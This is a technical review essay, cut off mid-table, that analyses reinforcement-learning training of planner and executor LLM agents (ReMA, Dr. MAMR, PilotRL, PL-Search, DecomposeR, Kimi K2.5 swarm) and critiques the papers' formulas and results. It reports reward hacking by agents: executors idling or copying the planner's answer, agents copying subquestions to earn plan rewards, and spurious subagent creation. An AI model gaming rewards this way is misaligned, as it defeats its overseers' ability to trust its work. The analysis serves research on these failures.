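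The most accurate modular network was also the least faithful. Its count module received the objects' visual features, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. In one case it correctly counted three objects although the find module's output was meaningless for most of the boxes. A count module that only adds up the find module's probabilities can't compensate for such errors, so the network can count correctly only if the find module improves.

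The last three rows test two more changes. The first is to train the find and filter modules on a separate dataset that labels the objects they should select. The second is to hide from each module the words it isn't supposed to use. Without the second change, a module that should have found llamas selected none, presumably because it had access to the word "eating" elsewhere in the sentence and was searching for llamas that were eating.

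Supervising the modules raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. Restricting what the modules could see did reduce it. The most faithful network was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the one with the flexible count module, which is a rough estimate of the gap that Ought's argument left open. But its faithfulness score was 0.47, only about half the maximum, so fully faithful modules might reduce accuracy further. It did particularly badly on rare objects, scoring 0.71 at finding dogs and 0.05 at finding safety pins.

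### The same test on text

On DROP, a benchmark of questions about paragraphs, a network might have to find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game. One module should mark every touchdown and another should pick the longest. People marked the correct passages for 215 questions. If a module should select $N$ passages and gives passage $i$ a total probability of $p_i$, its error is

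$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

so lower is better. With two touchdowns, a module that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an error of 1.4. One that gives 0.9 to the first and 0.001 to the second has an error of 7.0, mostly for missing the second.

The network trained without any labels for its modules had an average error of 11.2 and an answer score of 65.3. The researchers then used simple rules to generate labels for the modules that find numbers and dates. With these labels, the error fell to 6.5 and the answer score on this benchmark rose slightly, to 65.7. The general find module's error also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6, although it had no labels of its own.

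The choice of modules also mattered. Adding a module that could read an answer directly from the paragraph, bypassing all the others, raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but also raised the error from 6.9 to 9.5, because the other modules got no training whenever the network used this shortcut. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing also did harm, because the find module then had to look for the longest touchdown instead of all touchdowns. Likewise, if a designer leaves a necessary step out of an approved structure, a step with a different name may end up doing its work.

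Faithful modules didn't always handle unfamiliar questions better. On images, the least faithful network tended to do best with new kinds of program. On text, networks trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" had to answer questions about minimums and "less than", and supervising the modules raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. So faithful modules may help a developer who expects questions to change, even if a test on familiar questions shows no benefit.

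The modules in these experiments never learned their assigned tasks, so they had no working ability for training to erode. ReMA is a closer test of erosion because it starts with language models that can already plan and calculate.

### ReMA: a planner and an executor that learn together

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides mathematical reasoning between a planner, called the "meta-thinking agent", and an executor, called the "reasoning agent". One problem is to count the points with whole-number coordinates strictly inside a rectangle with corners at (±5, ±4). Without a plan, the model counted 99 points including the boundary, subtracted 40 for the boundary, which counts each corner twice, and answered 59. With a planner, the executor was instructed to find the boundaries and count only the points strictly between them. It multiplied 9 by 7 and got the correct answer, 63.

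In the simpler version of ReMA, the planner writes one plan and the executor writes one solution. They are separate copies of the same model, and training alternates between them, updating one while the other is frozen. The executor's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a wrong answer that isn't in that format. The planner's reward is the average correctness of the executor's answers, with a penalty of −1 if the planner writes an answer in the answer format. The penalty helps keep the two roles apart.

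These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | One untrained agent | One agent trained on answers | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20.1% | 25.5% | 26.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.9% | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 50.5% | 53.1% |

ReMA had the best average for all three models, but Qwen2.5-7B's improvement over the untrained model comes entirely from two small competition sets. It solved four more problems on each, while its average on the other five benchmarks fell slightly.

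A second version lets the agents take turns. The planner writes instructions and the executor replies to each one, until the planner ends the discussion and the executor gives the answer. Both agents use the same weights and differ only in their prompts. Every turn gets the same final score, which is 1 only if the answer is correct and the planner ended the discussion properly. Training accuracy rose from about 55% to 70%, and average accuracy on the test benchmarks rose by about 5 points. But the results depended heavily on settings such as the maximum length of a turn. With some settings, the model repeated itself at great length or gave empty replies after a few turns.

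### When the executor stops working

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated the empty replies in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. They call an agent "lazy" when it contributes almost nothing while another does the work. In their main example, the task is to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. ReMA's planner did the whole calculation in its first message, but it accounted for the repeated L and missed the repeated E, so it got 7!/2! = 2,520. The executor sent an empty reply, the planner ended the discussion, and the executor copied 2,520 as the final answer.

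The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. Agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' remedy got this right: the planner asked which letters were repeated, and the executor found both pairs and did the calculation. In other ReMA runs, the executor was less obviously idle because it summarised or copied the planner's message instead of leaving a blank.

To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues hide one step from the model and check how much its predictions for the next step change. They do this by blocking the model's attention to the words of that step, and they measure the change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical. Suppose the model has two options for its next step. If hiding the executor's calculation changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the divergence is

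$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76.$$

Hiding a blank reply would change almost nothing. Hiding a copy of the planner's message would also have little effect, because the original would still be visible.

Catching a step that appears in the log but doesn't affect the result requires this kind of intervention. But it measures influence, not usefulness. A wrong calculation can strongly influence the next step, while an executor that carefully checks a correct plan and agrees with it may have very little influence. The measure also misses effects that appear only later in the discussion.

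Before ReMA training, the executor and the planner both had substantial influence. During training, the executor's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. This is better evidence of erosion than most studies offer, because it comes from tracking the same system throughout training.

### The accuracy scores are harder to interpret

Zhang and colleagues report that the agents scored 75.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, before ReMA training and 74.4% after it. New prompts told the executor never to give trivial replies and told the planner to leave the final calculation to the executor. These prompts raised the score to 75.6% and reduced the difference in influence between the agents, but the executor still had less influence than before training. The full remedy scored 78.4%.

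The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three problems, so it could easily be chance. The 20-problem difference between ReMA and the remedy is more convincing.

The first two scores also seem to come from an earlier paper. Wan and colleagues had already published exactly 75.0% and 74.4% for the same model, but the first was for a single untrained agent and the second for the version of ReMA with one plan and one solution. All seven of Zhang and colleagues' untrained scores for this model match those in the earlier paper, as do four of their seven ReMA scores, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If Zhang and colleagues reused the numbers, the 74.4% doesn't measure the turn-taking version of ReMA, whose laziness they set out to explain.

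The full comparison covers three sizes of Qwen2.5. Dr. MAMR is Zhang and colleagues' name for the system with their remedy, and the scores are averages over the same seven benchmarks:

| Model size | Untrained | One agent trained with GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 30.6% | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7B | 50.2% | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14B | 55.4% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

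ReMA was more accurate than the untrained model at every size but less accurate than a single agent trained alone. For the 7B model, some of this gap could come from the training data, because Wan and colleagues trained on the MATH dataset, while Zhang and colleagues used DeepScaleR for this comparison.

### Does dividing by the number of turns cause laziness?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness mainly to ReMA's training formula, which divides each run's update by its number of turns, as AgentFlow's does. If a two-turn run and a six-turn run both succeed and have an advantage of 1, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the first run and 1/6 in the second, so each turn in the shorter run gets three times as much reinforcement.

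Zhang and colleagues found that lazy runs, those with blank or copied replies, had fewer turns on average over the first 20 training steps. They conclude that the division favours laziness even when a longer discussion would earn the same reward.

Their formula implies that the division penalises short runs more when the answer is wrong, although they claim it favours short runs by penalising them less. With an advantage of −1, each turn has a weight of −1/2 in the two-turn run and −1/6 in the six-turn run, so each turn in the short run gets three times the penalty. Their theorem compares only the sizes of the two updates, and a larger negative update is a larger penalty. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same pattern for GRPO's division by the number of tokens.

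This matters because the two effects can cancel. Suppose two lazy runs and two thorough runs each produce one right answer and one wrong one:

| Run | Turns | Answer | Advantage | Weight per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 2 | right | +1 | +0.50 |
| Lazy | 2 | wrong | −1 | −0.50 |
| Thorough | 6 | right | +1 | +0.17 |
| Thorough | 6 | wrong | −1 | −0.17 |

The lazy runs' weights add up to zero, and so do the thorough runs' weights. In general, let $s$ be the lazy runs' success rate, $p$ the success rate of the whole group, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its scores and $T$ the number of turns in a lazy run. The average weight on a lazy turn is then

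$$\frac{s-p}{\sigma T}.$$

Dividing by $T$ changes the size of this number but not its sign. If lazy runs succeed less often than the group as a whole, training discourages them, and does so more strongly because they have few turns. For example, if both thorough runs had succeeded, the average weight would have been about −0.29 on a lazy turn and +0.10 on a thorough one.

The division could still favour laziness. The calculation assumes that right and wrong lazy runs have the same number of turns. If lazy runs tend to be short when they succeed and long when they fail, their successes get more weight than their failures. This might happen because the planner solves easy problems immediately, while hard ones prolong the discussion.

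Another possibility is clipping, which ignores parts of an update that would change the model too much. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that positive and negative examples generally balance in GRPO, so its length bias matters little. In a related method that clips whole responses, the positive examples come to dominate and responses get shorter. ReMA clips whole turns, so it might have a similar imbalance.

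Zhang and colleagues didn't report how often lazy and thorough runs succeeded, the comparison that would best test their explanation. They argue that the bias is stronger for turns than for tokens because a run has far fewer turns. But the relative weight of two runs depends on the ratio of their lengths, which is the same for two and six turns as for 200 and 600 tokens.

Other systems use the same division, including the agent in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If the division alone caused laziness, the problem should be widespread.

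### The remedy and its parts

The first of Dr. MAMR's three changes to ReMA is to remove the division by the number of turns. Turns with the same advantage then have the same weight, but a six-turn run has three times the total weight of a two-turn run. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a similar change to GRPO, which drops the divisions by response length and standard deviation, reduces bias but makes updates noisier.

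The second change rewards steps for influencing the next one. During training, each step has only one continuation, so a single estimate of its influence could depend on how the model happened to phrase it. Zhang and colleagues therefore group steps from different runs that express nearly the same idea and average their influence. The published formula for one step is

$$\Delta\ell = \log p_{\text{hidden}} - \log p_{\text{visible}},$$

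where the two probabilities are those of the next step with the current step hidden and visible. This seems to have the wrong sign. If hiding a useful calculation lowers the probability of the next step from 0.5 to 0.1, the formula gives −1.6, and adding that to the advantage would penalise the calculation. The code may use the opposite sign, since the executor's influence rose during training as intended.

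The third change lets the executor discard its earlier replies and start again, because a longer discussion gives it more chances to build on an early mistake. Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart. They then rewarded a restart if hiding the earlier replies made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and penalized it if hiding them did the reverse.

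The advantage for a step combines the three signals:

$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.1\,C + 0.1\,R,$$

where $C$ is the normalised influence and $R$ the normalised restart reward. The final answer still provides most of the signal. A planner or executor could also try to earn the influence reward by writing things that change the next step without improving it, though the small weight limits the incentive.

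Zhang and colleagues tested versions of the 7B system that each left out one change:

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full remedy | 20.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Keeps the division by turns | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% | 45.0% |
| No influence reward | 13.3% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% | 43.6% |
| No restarts | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% | 47.2% |
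| ReMA | 13.3% | 50.0% | 57.9% | 42.6% | 41.0% |

Each change helped, and leaving out the influence reward lowered the score most. No version removes only the division, but the version without the influence reward comes close, since it removes the division and adds restarts. It scored 2.7 points above ReMA, compared with 9.1 for the full remedy. Unless learning to restart made the model worse, removing the division alone would account for less than a third of the improvement. Restoring the division in the full system lowered the score by 5 points, which suggests that removing it helps more in combination with the influence reward. These shares are rough because the differences amount to a few problems on the two smallest benchmarks.

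The table also contains only accuracy figures. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that removing the division reduces laziness without eliminating it, but they don't report the executor's influence in any of these versions. A version could be more accurate even if its executor had no more influence than before.

They also tried scoring each turn with a process reward model, a second model that judges steps of mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. The published formula suggests another explanation, because it adds the process score to the ratio between the model's current and previous probabilities for a turn, rather than to the reward. When that ratio is too high in a successful run, clipping cancels the update. A high process score could therefore make training ignore the best turns of successful runs while still penalising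 turns in failed ones. If the code matches the formula, this experiment is weak evidence about whether process supervision prevents laziness.

### Outcome rewards without the division

Training neural module networks on final answers left the find module unfaithful, even though the training involved no division by the number of turns. The version of ReMA with one plan and one solution also had no such division, and its agents still sometimes abandoned their roles.

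In one experiment, Wan and colleagues had the planner choose whether to split a problem into parts, rewrite it or give no plan. With a 1B model, the planner quickly settled on giving no plan, which Wan and colleagues think was the easiest way to avoid penalties for bad formatting. An 8B model learned to choose the kind of plan based on the problem's difficulty.

In another ReMA experiment, the planner received a reward when the executor's answers agreed with each other, whether or not they were correct. The planner began to write detailed solutions, often including the answer, in messages labelled "plan", and the executor began to check them in messages labelled "solution". A typical checking phrase became 30 times as common as under the ordinary reward. Counting blank replies would not have revealed this change, because both agents were still working. However, the reward wasn't a pure outcome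 reward, so the experiment shows only that roles can change while the formal division between the agents remains.

A shared final score gives an executor that does nothing as much credit as one that does its work. Zhang's survey of orchestration traces calls this "free-riding" and treats it as the language-model version of a long-known problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning. If the planner solves a problem correctly in its first message, the executor gets the same reward for a blank reply as for a careful calculation, as long as it copies the answer at the end. Outcome training then does nothing to preserve the executor's work. An orchestrator that can do the work itself can stop delegating for much the same reason.

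ReMA's design made it easier for the planner to take over the executor's work. Both roles use the same weights, so the planner can calculate anything the executor can. The simpler version penalized the planner for writing the answer, but the reward that Wan and colleagues describe for the turn-taking version has no such penalty. The prompts against trivial replies partly restored the executor's influence, which suggests that the executor had contributed little partly because the roles were loosely defined.

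Free-riding doesn't explain everything. It predicts that the executor becomes idle when its work makes no difference to the result. In the ELLIPSE example, a working executor would probably have caught the planner's mistake, so an outcome reward should have favoured keeping it. ReMA's average training reward also collapsed to zero after about 150 steps with the 7B model, and after only 20 with the 3B model. A system that was only exploiting its reward would have kept scoring well. The training was unstable in some way, which may have partly caused the executor's decline. Single agents can have a similar problem. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes agents whose written reasoning becomes formulaic and less connected to the input after reinforcement learning, even when average measures of performance look stable.

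The executor probably became idle more because the final score doesn't distinguish the two agents' work than because of the division by turns. The division may have made the problem worse, but the calculation above gives no reason for it to favour lazy runs that fail more often. Designers could test this directly by training ReMA twice, changing only the division, and comparing the executor's influence and the success rates of lazy and thorough runs. If the executor became idle both times, correcting the formula wouldn't be enough to keep it working, and the designers would need to reward its contribution separately or freeze the executor.

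## PilotRL and Plan Before Search: adding a reward for following the plan

In ReMA, an executor that did nothing could get as much reward as one that did its work. A designer can add a separate reward for following the plan. *PilotRL* uses this reward early in training and then removes it. *Plan Before Search* keeps it throughout training, but gives it only when the answer is completely wrong.

PilotRL uses one model as both planner and executor. The model writes a plan for the whole task, takes an action, then revises the remaining steps based on what happened. In one grid-world example, it has to reach a red ball four steps ahead and three to the right. It plans to turn right, move forward three times, turn left and go to the ball, and it follows that plan in six actions. An agent without a plan walks too far, loses track of the ball and takes 14 actions.

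### PilotRL's three stages

1. Following plans. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, writes the plans. The reward adds up three parts: format, task performance and adherence. For adherence, DeepSeek-V3 compares each action with the current step of the plan and gives 2 for full compliance, 1 for partial compliance and 0 for none.
2. Writing plans. The model now learns to write the plans itself, and a score for plan quality replaces the adherence score. DeepSeek-V3 marks each plan from 1 to 5 for correctness, how easily the agent can carry it out, and standard format.
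3. Doing both. The reward covers only format and task performance. (Kimi K2.5's agent swarm also phases out its extra rewards during training.)

The task performance score is 2 if the agent finishes efficiently, 1 if it finishes with detours and 0 if it fails, so even the last stage rewards efficiency as well as success.

*PilotRL* normalises the parts of its reward before adding them. If each part then runs from 0 to 1, the first stage gives the same 2 points to an attempt that ignores the plan but finishes efficiently and to one that follows the plan but fails, which creates a strong incentive to follow plans.

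These are average scores out of 100 on six sets of tasks, two of which the models hadn't trained on:

| Model | Untrained, no plan | Trained without plans | PilotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 63.6 | 68.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 41.7 | 63.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on format and task performance, which the models in the middle column also had. DeepSeek-V3 had an unusually large role in the experiment, simulating the environments, writing the first stage's plans, and grading both the training attempts and the final tests. People agreed with about 98% of a sample of its judgements, and PilotRL kept its lead when other models replaced DeepSeek-V3.

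The ablations, averaged over the three models, test whether each stage contributes:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| All three stages | 69.6 |
| First two stages swapped | 68.5 |
| No last stage | 67.8 |
| All rewards at once | 67.3 |
| No plan-following stage | 66.7 |
| No plan-writing stage | 66.6 |

Leaving out the plan-following stage lowered performance by 2.9 points. That version also didn't practise on DeepSeek-V3's plans, so the missing adherence reward may account for only part of the drop. The version trained with all rewards at once also wrote its own plans from the start. The most direct test of the extra rewards would be a version that had plans but was trained only on format and task performance, and there was no such version.

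*PilotRL* also reports that one model in both roles scored an average of 3.9 points higher than separate models. But the separate models had no joint final training stage. They were only 2.1 points behind the single model without that stage.

### Adherence after its reward stops

PilotRL stopped rewarding plan adherence after the first stage of training but kept measuring it, which few studies of plan following do. In Llama3.1-8B, the only model whose scores the paper reports, adherence rose markedly during the first stage, then stayed stable, with slight growth, until training ended.

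However, several things made it easy for the agent to keep following its plans. The plan-writing stage still encouraged this indirectly, because the judge's mark for ease of execution depended on whether the agent followed the plan. Only the last stage lacked this incentive, and it lasted just one pass through 5,725 tasks, or about 22 batches of 256. The penalty for detours continued, and the plans were generally useful, so the agent had little to gain by ignoring them.

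The plan also kept changing. If the executor departs from it, the planner can revise the later steps to match what the executor did. The planner can also learn to write steps that the executor would have taken anyway. Either would keep the adherence score high even if the plan had little influence on the executor. The plan-quality score dipped at the start of the last stage and then recovered. *PilotRL* tentatively attributes this to the planner adjusting to the executor's abilities.

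As in Plan-and-Act, constant replanning improved performance but made a person's approval of the initial plan less meaningful. In the grid-world game, the trained Llama model scored 68.2 when it revised the plan after every action, 62.6 after every two and 53.3 after every five. The model had trained with constant revision, so one trained to work from a fixed plan might lose less performance when it revises less often.

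### Plan Before Search: a bonus for failed attempts

PL-Search, the system in *Plan Before Search*, answers questions that need several searches. In one example, the agent must find which club the winner of the 2007 Ballon d'Or, a football award, played for in 2012. It first writes one subquestion about who won the award and another about where that player was in 2012. For each one, it writes some reasoning, searches, and summarises what it found. It identifies Kaká, then Real Madrid. An agent without a plan puts both parts into one search, finds pages about later awards, and answers "Lionel Messi".

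The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + [R_{\text{ans}} = 0] \times R_{\text{aux}}, \qquad R_{\text{aux}} = 0.1\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{plan}},$$

where the bracket is 1 if the answer score is zero and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{ans}}$ is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, measured by $F_1$, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for a correctly formatted attempt. For the plan reward, let $p_k$ be the $k$-th subquestion and $t_k$ the agent's reasoning at that step. The alignment score is their average word overlap,

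$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_1(p_k, t_k),$$

and $R_{\text{plan}}$ is 1 if $S$ is above 0.25 and $S$ itself otherwise.

Suppose that an attempt has the right format, that following the plan gives an overlap above 0.25, and that ignoring it gives none. The four possible rewards are:

| Answer | Plan followed | Plan ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A right answer earns the same reward whether or not the agent followed its plan, so the plan reward only distinguishes between failures. The designers didn't want the extra terms to interfere with attempts that were at least partly right. A small side effect is that a rambling answer that is partly right can score less than a completely wrong answer from an agent that followed its plan. For example, if the correct answer has two words, a 15-word answer containing one of them scores only 0.12.

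How much pressure this puts on the agent depends on how often it succeeds. Let $a$ be its success rate on a question when it follows the plan and $b$ its success rate when it ignores the plan. Following has the higher average reward if

$$a + 0.2(1-a) > b + 0.1(1-b), \quad\text{or}\quad b - a < \frac{1-a}{9}.$$

The bonus can outweigh a disadvantage of up to 5.6 percentage points if following the plan succeeds half the time, but only 1.1 points if it succeeds 90% of the time. The agent therefore has the least incentive to follow the plan on questions it usually gets right, which are probably also the ones where it least needs one.

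The plan reward has a weight of only 0.1, but on questions that the agent always gets wrong, the pressure to earn it can be as strong as the pressure to answer correctly is on other questions. PL-Search trains with GRPO on groups of five attempts. If all five fail but two follow the plan, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.22 for the two attempts that followed the plan and −0.82 for the other three. The advantages would be the same if the agent ignored its plan every time but got two of the five answers right.

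### Restating the subquestion

An agent can earn the plan reward by repeating the subquestion. In the football example, the first subquestion is "Identify the winner of the 2007 Ballon d'Or", and the agent essentially reasons that it needs to find the winner of the 2007 Ballon d'Or. The overlap is about 0.7, well above the threshold, although the reasoning adds nothing to the plan.

When the designers removed the threshold and used $S$ directly as the reward, the agent began copying subquestions word for word into its reasoning. Training collapsed around step 90, and the average score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1. A failed attempt with the right format and perfect copying would have earned 0.2, so the agent ended up with less than the full reward for copying. Copying may have started as reward hacking, but the collapse must also have involved some training instability.

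The threshold helps because closer copying earns nothing extra once the overlap passes 0.25. But the rest of the reasoning doesn't have to be relevant. If every word is counted, an agent could repeat an eight-word subquestion, add 47 unrelated words and still have an overlap above 0.25. An agent could also lose the reward by thinking carefully at greater length, or by addressing the subquestion in different words. And because the formula doesn't compare the subquestion with the search query, the evidence or the final answer, an agent could restate each subquestion, search for something else and still earn the reward.

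Raising the threshold slightly lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks, from 43.0% at 0.25 to 42.0% at 0.5 and 41.6% at 0.75.

The plan reward improved accuracy. On four benchmarks of multi-step questions, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 37.0% correctly with the reward and 35.3% without it. A version of the same model tuned to follow instructions got 36.9% with it and 34.4% without. AutoRefine, which searches and summarises in the same way but writes no plan, got 32.5% and 32.2% with the two versions of the model, so much of the improvement over AutoRefine remained without the plan reward. These accuracy figures don't measure how often the trained agents followed their plans.

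The reward also wasn't enough to teach planning to most models. The instruction-tuned model varied its attempts too little to discover reasoning that matched its subquestions, and Qwen3-4B trained steadily for about 50 steps before its output became incoherent. To give the models a better start, the designers first trained them to imitate 4,500 attempts by a small model that had learned to plan. They selected attempts with the right format and a correct answer, and preferred those with more searches, varied queries and longer summaries. None of these criteria required the reasoning to match the subquestions, so some of the examples may not have followed their plans.

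### Training planning and execution in separate stages

Three other systems divide training into two stages but differ in what they reward and what they freeze. *WebAnchor* trains one model to search the web. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (Qiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate planner and executor that draw on a memory of past searches. *DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) trains a planner and an "answerer" to write research reports.

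| Study | Reward in the first stage | Reward in the second stage | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebAnchor* | Quality of the first plan | Exactly correct answer | Nothing |
| Qiao and colleagues | Executor: mostly correct answers | Planner: mostly correct answers | The planner, then the executor |
| Hussain and colleagues | Planner: properties of the plan | Answerer: carrying out the plan and writing a good report | The planner in the second stage |

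WebAnchor began by testing how much an agent's first step matters. For questions that an agent got right only some of the time, the test fixed either a correct or an incorrect first step and generated eight continuations. Starting with an incorrect step lowered success by 24 to 31 percentage points on three benchmarks. This is a good way to check whether a plan affects the result, but the test used an agent from before WebAnchor's own training. Repeating it after training would show whether the plan still affects the result.

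In WebAnchor's first stage, a language model scores only the opening plan, on qualities such as whether it covers every condition in the question and whether someone could carry it out as written. The second stage trains the whole attempt, including the plan, on exact answers, with no reward for following the plan. These are the results for the largest model on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online:

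| Training | Correct answers | Plan coverage | Plan alignment | Plan efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 44.0% | 36.0 | 61.2 | 53.8 |
| First plan only | 42.0% | 48.2 | 67.2 | 65.4 |
| First plan, then answers | 46.0% | 50.2 | 67.0 | 63.4 |

The plan scores barely changed after the second stage, which suggests that training on answers didn't damage the quality of the plans. But these "alignment" scores measure how well the plan fits the question, and *WebAnchor* reports no measure of whether the agent followed it. The scores may also be unreliable. Two rows of the published comparisons have identical success rates and so seem to describe the same model, but their alignment scores are 58.2 and 43.4. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because the text has 42.0% instead of 44.0% as the result of training only on answers, which would double the gain.

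### Alternating between the two roles

Qiao and colleagues train the executor first, using plans from a frozen, untrained planner. The executor's reward is 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.2 for a successful tool call and 0.1 for correct format. They describe this stage as teaching the executor to understand and follow plans, but the reward has no term for following them. If the untrained planner often writes poor plans, the executor could learn to work around them.

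They then freeze the executor and train the planner. As with AgentFlow, the planner's reward comes mainly from the executor's success. The planner receives 0.7 if the final answer is correct, 0.2 if the executor's first answer was correct, 0.05 for revising the plan only when the first answer was wrong, and 0.05 for format. A plan that works immediately earns 1, and a failed plan followed by a successful revision earns 0.8. The planner can also continue training while the system is in use, with the executor still frozen. Freezing the executor prevents it from drifting further from the plans, but doesn't correct the problem if it has already learned to ignore them.

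The ablations suggest that planning helps. The system averaged 48.6% on both its image-based and its text-only benchmarks with a large untrained planner that could use the memory and revise its plans. A much smaller trained planner raised these averages to 51.0% and 50.3%, and continued training during use raised them to 53.6% and 53.5%. Qiao and colleagues conclude that their method makes the executor better at following plans, but these ablations measure only accuracy, which could also have improved because the executor became better at searching.

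The approach also improved stronger executors. With GPT-5.4 as the executor, accuracy rose by 8.9 points on a benchmark of image questions and 6.4 points on a benchmark of text questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gains were under 2 points. But the planner trained with the new executor and had access to the memory, so these results don't show that plans written for one executor work for another.

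### Rewarding the planner without reading the report

Hussain and colleagues never use the finished report to reward their planner. The plan is a graph in which some nodes are searches, others combine the evidence from several searches, and the last one is the report. A program runs the searches, and the planner can revise the graph once after seeing the results. The planner and answerer are the same 8-billion-parameter model with a small set of added weights for each role, so the designers can train one role without changing the other.

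The planner earns nothing for an invalid graph. For a valid one, the reward combines three things:

- how closely the text of the plan matches a list of points that a good report should cover, which another model wrote in advance
- whether the searches are relevant and different from each other
- whether the graph has enough branches and uses evidence in more than one place.

Part of the score for breadth is $1 - 1/k$, where $k$ is the number of searches, so going from one search to two adds 0.5, but from four to eight adds only 0.125. This limits the incentive to pad the plan with extra searches. The planner could still raise its score by mentioning the right topics without planning a useful investigation. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the matching can give too much credit to text that is similar in meaning but incomplete.

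They compared this method with training both roles together on a single score for the final answer. Separate training did 3.7 to 4.7 points better on three benchmarks. That comparison changes both the schedule and the rewards, so it can't show which one mattered more. To test the plans alone, they gave them to GPT-4.1 and had it write the reports:

| Planner | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
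|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.4 | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Trained jointly on the final answer | 37.5 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Trained on properties of the plan | 39.8 | 39.7 | 69.4 |

The plans that led to the best reports came from the planner that was never rewarded for a report. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so the plans can't have depended on habits that only the planner and the answerer shared. Joint training on the final answer also improved the plans, but by less.

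DecomposeR's second stage is also the only one of the three that directly rewards carrying out the plan. Each node that combines evidence lists key points to cover, and the answerer earns more for covering them. The scores for the nodes go through a kind of harmonic mean that penalizes neglecting any one of them. If the answerer fully covers one of two nodes and skips the other, its execution score is

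$$\frac{2}{\frac{1}{1+1}+\frac{1}{1+0}} - 1 = \frac{1}{3},$$

compared with 1/2 for an ordinary average. The rest of the reward comes from a judge's score for the report and from the share of each branch's words that appear in it.

The word-sharing term is meant to keep the answerer using its intermediate conclusions, so it addresses the form of erosion in which a step continues but no longer affects the result. But it has a similar weakness to PL-Search's plan reward, because the answerer could copy words from a branch without relying on its conclusion. Hussain and colleagues plot the execution reward during training, but they compare their method with joint training only on report quality. A better test of whether the answerer relies on a branch would be to replace that branch's conclusion with a different one before the answerer writes the report.

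## Kimi K2.5's agent swarm: learning when to split a task

DecomposeR rewards its planner for producing several branches, whereas Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, leaves even the decision to split a task to training. The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an "agent swarm" whose orchestrator can do a task itself or create subagents to work on parts of it in parallel. According to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, the swarm can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, with no predefined roles or workflow.

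The orchestrator can search, browse and run code. It also has one tool that creates a subagent from a name and a description of its role, and another that assigns the subagent a task in ordinary language. When a subagent finishes, it sends back a single message, so the orchestrator doesn't have to read the subagent's searches.

Moonshot's training method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies from an earlier point in training, small ones at first and then larger ones. *Kimi K2.5* explains that whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each subagent worked. Freezing the subagents means training doesn't have to divide the credit among them. But as with AgentFlow's planner, a pointless assignment in a successful attempt still gets the same reinforcement as a useful one.

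### Rewards for creating and finishing

The reward for an attempt is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}},$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete.

The reward for creating subagents is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Moonshot doesn't explain in detail how this happens. Early in training, the orchestrator probably divides tasks badly, so it succeeds more often alone and training reinforces working alone. Once it stops creating subagents, it produces no successful divided attempts for training to reinforce.

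But an orchestrator can earn that reward through *spurious parallelism*, creating many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. The designers added the reward for finishing to discourage this. Moonshot hasn't published the weights or the scale of each term, so the numbers below are invented. Both weights start at 0.2, and all four attempts succeed at the task.

| Attempt | Creating | Finishing | Reward early in training | Reward at the end |
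|---|---|---|---|---|
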